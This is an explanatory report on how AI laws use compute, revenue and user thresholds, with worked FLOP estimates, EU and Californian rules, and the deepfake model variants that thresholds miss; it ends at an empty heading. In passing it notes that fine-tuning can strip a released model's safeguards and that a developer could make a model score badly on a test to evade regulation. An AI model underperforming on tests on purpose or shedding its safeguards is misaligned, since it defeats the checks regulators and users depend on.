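# Size thresholds in AI regulation and whether obligations should reach small and open-weight models

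## What the rules regulate and who they bind

A size threshold in AI regulation is a measurable cut-off above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers have based thresholds on the computation used to train a model, a company's revenue, the number of people who use a product, and what a model can do in tests. Some laws also reduce the obligations of developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it has put these thresholds in question. The EU's version has applied since August 2026 and has no size threshold, and California dropped its threshold of one million monthly users in September 2026.

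Suppose a company trains an image generator, keeps it on its own servers and offers it to millions of people through a website. Every picture passes through the company's machines, so the company can mark each one, refuse some requests and change the software overnight. Now suppose a hobbyist downloads an image model that another company has published, trains it a little further on photographs of one person, and uploads the result for others to download. The hobbyist has no servers or revenue and cannot see what anyone does with the file.

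There are many such hobbyists. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96% depicted women. Making a variant took as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

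### Models, systems and weights

A developer trains a model, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers to useful values, and the learned numbers are called weights. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A system is what people actually use, meaning the model together with other software, which includes at least an interface for typing a request and seeing the result. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) that the marking duty in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to systems. A developer who publishes only weights has not yet made a system to which that duty applies.

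A closed model stays with its developer, and outsiders can use it only through a website or an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies or take those copies back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, discusses this inability to recall a model along with a second problem, which is that people can get round a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

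Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of training a model on images of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Most of the deepfake variants they counted were made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If one layer of the model is a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B might be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000. Fine-tuning that layer then means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The uploaded file may hold only B and A for each layer, which work only when added to the base model. A person can therefore publish a working deepfake generator without publishing a complete model, which complicates any law that applies its rules to "the model".

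In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce outputs collected from a larger one, without needing access to the larger model's weights. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation. This is a problem for laws that classify models by the computation used to build them.

An "open-weight" model is one whose weights people can download, while "free and open-source" mostly describes a model's licence. In EU law, a model is free and open-source if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer has made the weights, the architecture and information on usage public. The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, use "Open Weights AI" more narrowly, only for models under an open-source licence, and call a model "Weights Available AI" if its licence restricts, say,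 commercial use. The wider sense of "open-weight", which covers both, is better for questions of control, because a licence restriction does not stop a downloaded model from running.

The licence matters a good deal for exemptions, though. RedMonk, in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, sorted 40 downloadable models by the ministers' categories and found half under open-source licences and half under restricted ones. None came with the full training code that the ministers require for the label "Open Source AI". An exemption that depends on a free licence would not cover about half of that sample, even though all the models are downloadable.

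### The chain from developer to user

Several kinds of actor may stand between the first training run and a picture on someone's phone.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the base model | Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models |
| Downstream modifier | Alters a released model, usually by fine-tuning | The hobbyist |
| Hosting platform | Offers weights or code for download | Civitai; Hugging Face, a larger site for models of all kinds |
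| Application maker | Builds a model into a website or app | A phone app that runs Stable Diffusion behind its own interface |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its work | An advertising agency |
| Online platform | Carries the finished content | A social network |
| User | Makes or views content privately | Someone designing a Christmas card |

The company with the closed generator fills most of these roles itself, while in the hobbyist's case different people fill them, and those people may never have been in contact.

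The EU AI Act is built mainly around two roles, the provider and the deployer. Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Because placing something on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", someone who uploads models purely for fun is arguably not a provider.

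A party's role depends on what it does. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that takes another provider's generative system, modifies it with new training data and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the first provider remains responsible for the original. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity is a deployer, but its client is not, as long as the client only ordered the advertisement and had no involvement in how the agency used AI.

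Hosts are harder to classify. Hugging Face lets visitors run many models on its pages, using an interface it supplies for a model someone else controls. Rijsbosch and colleagues think one could argue that this makes Hugging Face the provider in some cases, but they leave the point open. Whatever its legal status, a host can ban models, though they may reappear on another host. Civitai eventually banned models of real people, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation suggesting that about 5,000 of them then appeared on Hugging Face.

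The European Commission interprets the rules as not treating online platforms that only pass on other people's content as deployers, but it strongly encourages them to preserve marks. Private users have no obligations under these rules. Someone who puts a deepfake on a personal Christmas card does not have to label it, but the provider of the tool must still ensure that the image carries a machine-readable mark.

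### Safety duties and marking duties

AI laws with thresholds pursue at least two different aims, and a cut-off that suits one may be wrong for the other.

Safety duties address rare, severe harm from the most capable models: help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a loss of human control. They typically require a developer to assess such risks before release and reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. The AI Act calls this kind of risk "systemic risk" and defines it as arising from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Few organisations can train such models, so a threshold that covers only the largest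 developers misses little of the danger, at least until smaller models gain the same capabilities.

Marking duties address everyday deception, which any realistic generator can produce. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill that removed the state's user cut-off, gives examples. Fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade pupils circulated at a California middle school in February 2024. A multinational company lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant was fake. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging it. All of this had happened by early 2024, so the generators of that time were good enough, and nobody can withdraw the open-weight ones. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented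 that such harms occur, including scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery, but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

The two families overlap a little. The European Commission accepts that marking built into the model may help the developer of a systemic-risk model meet its safety duties. But a small image generator can be a serious tool for fraud without posing any systemic risk.

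### Metadata, watermarks and labels

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as when a photo was taken or which program made an image. Anyone can edit or delete it, and social media sites often strip it automatically. A cryptographic signature, as in the industry standard C2PA, lets others check that the metadata is authentic but does not stop anyone from removing it.

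A machine-readable watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to pixel values, that a matching detector can find but a viewer does not notice. A developer can add it to the finished picture or, in models that refine random noise into an image, plant a pattern in the starting noise. Deleting the metadata does not remove the watermark, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that screenshots, compression and editing software can. The committee also warns that a person can forge a watermark by feeding a genuine photograph through a generator that returns it unchanged except for the mark.

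A visible label is a logo in the corner, a caption or a notice that viewers can see without a detector. A person can often crop it out in seconds.

Metadata and watermarks can both carry provenance data, which is information about where a file came from and how people have changed it. California uses the term "latent disclosure" for a mark that software can read but people do not notice. In the EU, providers are responsible for machine-readable marks and deployers for visible labels on deepfakes, as Garina explains in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). She adds that no single marking technique yet meets all the Act's quality requirements, so the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages providers to combine several.

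Before the EU duties took effect, large providers put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images more often than small ones did. Rijsbosch and colleagues made at least two images with each of 50 popular image generators, then searched the files and the providers' documentation for marks. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems. These were 8 of the 10 from companies that ran their own models in their own products, and 11 of the other 40, which were mostly apps and web pages built on someone else's model. Only four of the 50 always put a visible label on the test deepfake. The search would have missed undisclosed watermarks with no public detector, so the true number of systems with machine-readable marks may be somewhat higher. Still, most of the systems without detected marks came from smaller operators, which a size threshold would exempt.

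### Why lawmakers draw lines, and how a line can miss

One argument for thresholds is that compliance has costs that do not shrink with the firm. If a detection tool and its paperwork cost €50,000 a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of €1 billion spends 0.005% of it on compliance, while one with €500,000 spends a tenth. Regulators also have limited staff. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai alone, of which 33,804 were flagged as imitations of real people, and no authority will inspect that many files one by one. A figure in a statute also gives legal certainty, because a company can count its users, whereas lawyers can argue for years about whether its model poses a "systemic risk".

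A threshold is convenient, but it measures a stand-in for danger. It can be over-inclusive, binding people who contribute little to the harm in question, or under-inclusive, missing people who contribute a lot. A marking duty that starts at one million users is both, because it binds a popular app that draws only obvious cartoons and misses a hobbyist who has fewer users but contributes a lot to the harm. Moving the number up or down reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better stand-in.

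How much each error matters depends on the duty. Missing a single model could allow enormous damage under a safety duty, but it hardly matters under a marking duty, where the harm comes from many missed generators together. The deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged roughly 430 downloads each. Together they could reach 15 million downloads without any one of them coming near a million users, and each downloaded copy can produce as many pictures as its owner likes.

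## Thresholds set by training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have used it mostly for safety duties, and three thresholds recur. The European Commission generally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The main American rules start at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the lowest European threshold.

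### How developers estimate training compute

For a typical language model, the estimate needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, processed during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

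Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion). The largest model in the family, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Tokens count each time the model trains on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens.

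The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token. Since the legal test is the number of operations performed, the right input for these models is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

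A developer can also start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieved. This method suits image generators, for which counting tokens makes little sense. Stable Diffusion 1's developers reported using 150,000 hours of chip time on A100s, whose peak is roughly 300 trillion operations a second. Training therefore took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips achieved 30% of their peak, or about 8 × 10^22 if they achieved the 50% that the Commission assumes in its own examples.

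The two methods can give quite different results. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. If the chips ran at 50% of peak performance, that is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5 times the formula's result. Both estimates still put the model on the same side of every threshold.

| Model | Working | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 150,000 A100-hours at 30–50% of peak | 5–8 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
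| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

Anyone can download the weights of all four.

A developer near a threshold also has to know which operations to count. For the 10^25 presumption, the European Commission wants a cumulative total that covers the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 for training, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and neither does the compute used to train a larger model from which the developer distilled the new one. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have taken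 slightly more than 10^25.

### The two European lines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. Because developers needed something simple to check, the European Commission added an "indicative criterion" that does not appear in the Act. A model meets it if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The criterion has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

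The Commission based the threshold on eight models with roughly a billion parameters each, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The threshold is therefore near the bottom of that range, and it does not sort models by parameter count. One model with 600 million parameters is above it because its developer used 36 trillion training tokens, while another with 3.8 billion parameters is below it. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its smallest examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think were representative of the models the Act should cover.

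Developers of models trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations mainly have to produce documents: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act itself sets the 10^25 line, and a provider whose model crosses it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will, which can be before training ends, since companies reserve computing capacity long in advance. The Act presumes that a model above the line is as capable as the most advanced ones. The provider may argue otherwise, but it carries the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission decides.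 The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have already made a model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. It can also designate a model below the line as subject to the duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Of the four models in the table, only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Meta released it in July 2024, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

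### The line at 10^26

The American threshold comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) found that, as of April 2024, no publicly known model met the general threshold and one appeared to meet the biological one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

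California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that set thresholds for both compute and cost. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

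SB 1047's two main tests, 10^26 operations of training compute and $100 million in training cost, were nearly equivalent when the legislature wrote them. Heim assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, a standard AI chip of the time, and called that optimistic. At that price and 50% of peak speed, 10^26 operations cost almost exactly $100 million. But chips get cheaper per operation. If the price halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and the effective threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. A dollar figure therefore raises a compute threshold automatically, whether or not models at the old threshold have become safer.

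The 10^26 FLOP threshold remained in use after the order was revoked and the bill vetoed. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that sets safety and transparency requirements for developers of models above the threshold, with more duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also starts from that threshold, and South Korea uses it in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

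The US Treasury has set lower thresholds in its rules on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that these rules prohibit certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and require notice of certain others from 10^23. They add that neither the EU nor the American regulators have elaborated on why they chose their numbers.

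### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model could in principle take on all the duties of the original developer. The European Commission has limited this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again offers a compute threshold, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

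If the modifier trains the whole model on new text, 6 × P appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the modifier exceeds the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is 5 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own customer emails uses 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of that amount.

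The maker of a deepfake variant falls even further below the threshold. Hawkins and colleagues found that making one took about 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Even if the card sustained 100 trillion operations a second, the total would be 9 × 10^16 FLOP. A third of the compute for Stable Diffusion 1 is at least 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 200,000 times as much. The rule also applies only if the base model counts as general-purpose, and Stable Diffusion 1 is below the compute threshold for that too.

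Often the modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it. The one-third rule then applies to the legal threshold instead, so the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret can therefore greatly lower the limit for companies that build on its model. For example, if a systemic-risk model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, but one that did not know and could not estimate the figure could use only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

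A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is treated as posing it too, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". In its *General FAQ*, it presents the high threshold as a benefit, since most developers can adapt models without taking on a provider's obligations.

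Some of the changes that matter most for safety need little compute. Fine-tuning, for example, can remove a released model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Such a change could alter the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test, while using far less than one third of the original compute. The criterion also does not clearly add up modifications by different people. If one company adds 30% to the original compute and another adds 30% on top, neither has crossed the threshold, although the final model has had 60% more training compute than the one its first developer assessed. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat either company as a provider, but it would have to justify doing so on other grounds.

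### The case for compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds generally defend them as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and do not claim that compute measures danger directly. Heim takes this view, which he later developed in a paper with Leonie Koessler. He argues that once a model crosses the threshold, tests of what it can do should determine how much regulation it needs.

Compute has advantages for that limited purpose. It correlates with capability, and so roughly with the potential for harm. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. This matters for precautions that must be in place during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Companies that rent out computing power can see that a customer is running a very large job without seeing the model or its data, so an outsider can check a developer's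 figure. And because cost rises in step with compute, a high threshold exempts small developers. At the prices in Heim's paper, a training run costs about $100,000 at 10^23 FLOP, $10 million at 10^25, and $100 million at 10^26.

Heim also thinks a compute threshold is hard to dodge, since a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer could make a model do badly on one test without losing much of its general ability. But as Heim says, less compute means a weaker model only for a given architecture and training method, and most objections to compute thresholds concern changes in method.

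Heim describes compute thresholds as a way for governments to keep track of the most advanced models, and thinks many of AI's everyday effects on society call for rules on how people use it. Duties to mark AI-generated content address those everyday effects. A compute threshold low enough to catch Stable Diffusion 1 would also catch many models that don't generate images, and it would still miss the variants that hobbyists make from it. Compute is a poor guide to whether a picture will fool someone, so the strongest case for compute thresholds barely supports using them for marking duties.

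### Small models and specialised models

In his veto message, Governor Newsom criticised SB 1047 for applying only to the largest models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that the bill could hold back useful innovation without covering those models.

Regulators can at least partly address this problem by setting a lower threshold for models trained on a kind of data known to be hazardous, as the 2023 order did for biological data, but they must know the hazard in advance. SB 53 does not resolve the objection, though California's legislature accepted in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law also gives California's Department of Technology until 1 January 2027 to assess whether the definition of a frontier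 model still fits the technology.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be of much use. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model about a fifth of that. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

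The Falcon example shows why models should not be ranked by compute when they are only a factor of five apart. It is weaker evidence against a threshold meant to separate models trained with 10^26 operations from those trained with 10^23, a thousandfold gap. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, cite efficiency gains of a similar size, including that of Griffin, a Google DeepMind architecture that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. Such gains compound from year to year, though, and this threatens a fixed threshold more than any single small model does.

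Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also fear that developers will stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, and so release more error-prone models. They give no example. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, which summarises an issue paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), raises the related concern that the EU's thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in where the thresholds are set, were among the project's supporters.

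### Distillation, reasoning and falling costs

Distillation takes relatively little compute, and the EU's counting rules exclude the compute used to train the original model. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B generate a trillion tokens of text and then trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on them. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model adds 4.8 × 10^22. The developer counts both, for a total of about 8.6 × 10^23, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train the large model, so the new model is far below the systemic-risk threshold.

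In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, its model that solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. One of the small models, based on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then solved 56% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-V3. The small model's total training compute, including Alibaba's original training, was below 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of V3's. The competition is a narrow test, and the small model did not match V3's general knowledge. However, a narrow gain may be enough to matter to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill.

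New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, tries to close this gap. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it covers models distilled from a model that exceeds 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. California's SB 53 does not address distillation. A rule like New York's works only if someone can tell where a model's training data came from, which is hard to check if the developer collected another company's outputs without permission.

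R1 illustrates a second weakness, which is that a model can improve greatly with little additional compute. DeepSeek made R1 from the base version of V3 using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. By the company's figures, this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of what V3 had needed. The score on the same mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%. In EU terms, this was further development of the same model because DeepSeek was improving its own model. But an outside company could have done the same with the published weights and stayed far below the one-third threshold that would make it a provider.

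Part of R1's improvement comes from computation at the time of use, usually called inference. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a user can have a model attempt a problem 100 times and keep the best result. This costs 100 times as much to run but adds nothing to training compute. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can limit how long it reasons, while anyone with the weights can run the model for as long as they can afford. The expense offers some protection, since a person who wants strong results from a weak model has to pay for the extra computation on every problem.

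That expense is shrinking, however, because the price of running a model at a given level of skill has dropped steeply in recent years. The drop does not directly measure how much less training compute a given skill requires, since some of it comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. But a large part probably comes from smaller models that can do what only large ones could do before, and these models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

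If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given skill to a third each year, a skill that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the EU's threshold, would take 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. That is about half as much as Llama 3.1 8B used. A compute threshold can still identify frontier models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but it does not capture the smaller models that can pose the same dangers a few years later.

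### How many models will cross the lines

Fixed thresholds also cover more models each year because developers keep training larger ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They started with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of estimates of 3.4 and 6.3. They assumed that 40% of this computing power would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

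Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest consistently accounted for about 90% of all training compute from 2017 to 2023, those in the next band down for about 9%, and so on. The two researchers also had to assume what share of each year's total the largest model would use, and they varied it between roughly 5% and 50%. They then filled each band with randomly sized models until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

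| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted it to data from those same years and some of the intervals are wide. The estimates also depend heavily on the share assumed for the largest model. Past values of that share range from 10% to 46%, even excluding an outlier from 2018. The database leaves out less prominent models, so the true numbers may be higher.

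The number of models that regulators will have to supervise will differ from the forecast. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and some models above the threshold will not be general-purpose. Companies that modify a model heavily enough could add to the total. The forecast also counts models, while much of a regulator's work depends on the number of companies, and one company may release several models a year.

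When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, published when the Commission's guidelines came out that July, reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 possible ones. In April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

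### Whether the EU should move its line

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises as the technology improves. On that reading, the threshold should go up, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer among the most advanced. But if the threshold is meant to address a fixed danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, it should come down, because better training methods allow smaller models to pose that danger.

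One alternative is to define the threshold relative to the training compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But a model could fall outside the rule just because someone else had trained a bigger one, even though its own capabilities hadn't changed. A developer would also have to know its competitors' training compute, which they often keep secret.

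So far the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. In October 2025, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's own research centre. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed such a review among the priorities for 2026, while work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority.

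Bertuzzi reported that, as of 9 April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change. While the threshold remains at 10^25, a provider whose model exceeds it but is well behind the frontier must notify the Commission and argue its case individually. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 more models will cross the threshold in 2026.

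## Thresholds set by revenue, users or tested capability

Besides training compute, lawmakers can base a threshold on the developer's revenue, the number of people who use a product, or what a model does in tests. The frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois all start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

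### California's two tiers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets out the duties of each.

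Any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a short transparency report giving the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. Publishing weights counts as a release, since the law covers making a model available for modification or copying. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

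A large frontier developer must do all of this and also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report and, every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

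The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general cannot seek them from a smaller developer that meets only the compute test, even if it skips its transparency report or conceals an incident, so its reporting duties are close to voluntary. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

### What a revenue test measures

Revenue is a rough measure of whether a company can afford to comply. It is also easy to check, because accountants audit it, tax authorities record it, and listed companies publish it. Compute figures, by contrast, usually come from the developer or its cloud provider.

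Revenue is a poor measure of danger. California counts gross revenue from any source, so a supermarket group that trained a frontier model would qualify because of its grocery sales. The state also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays outside the upper tier until January 2028 and may release several models before then.

The more serious error is to exempt developers with money but no sales from the full duties. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the law's findings, but a start-up can raise a billion dollars from investors, train a model at the frontier and earn nothing, especially if it gives the weights away. The affiliates rule covers such a company only if it is under common control with a business that has the revenue, and an investor with a minority stake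 may well not have control. If a large company later buys the start-up, the full duties apply even though the model has not changed.

The law also requires the Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definition of "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers, a broader idea than high revenue. The department must consider whether developers can work out their status before training begins and whether outsiders can verify it. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to make them.

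### How New York and Illinois adopted the same test

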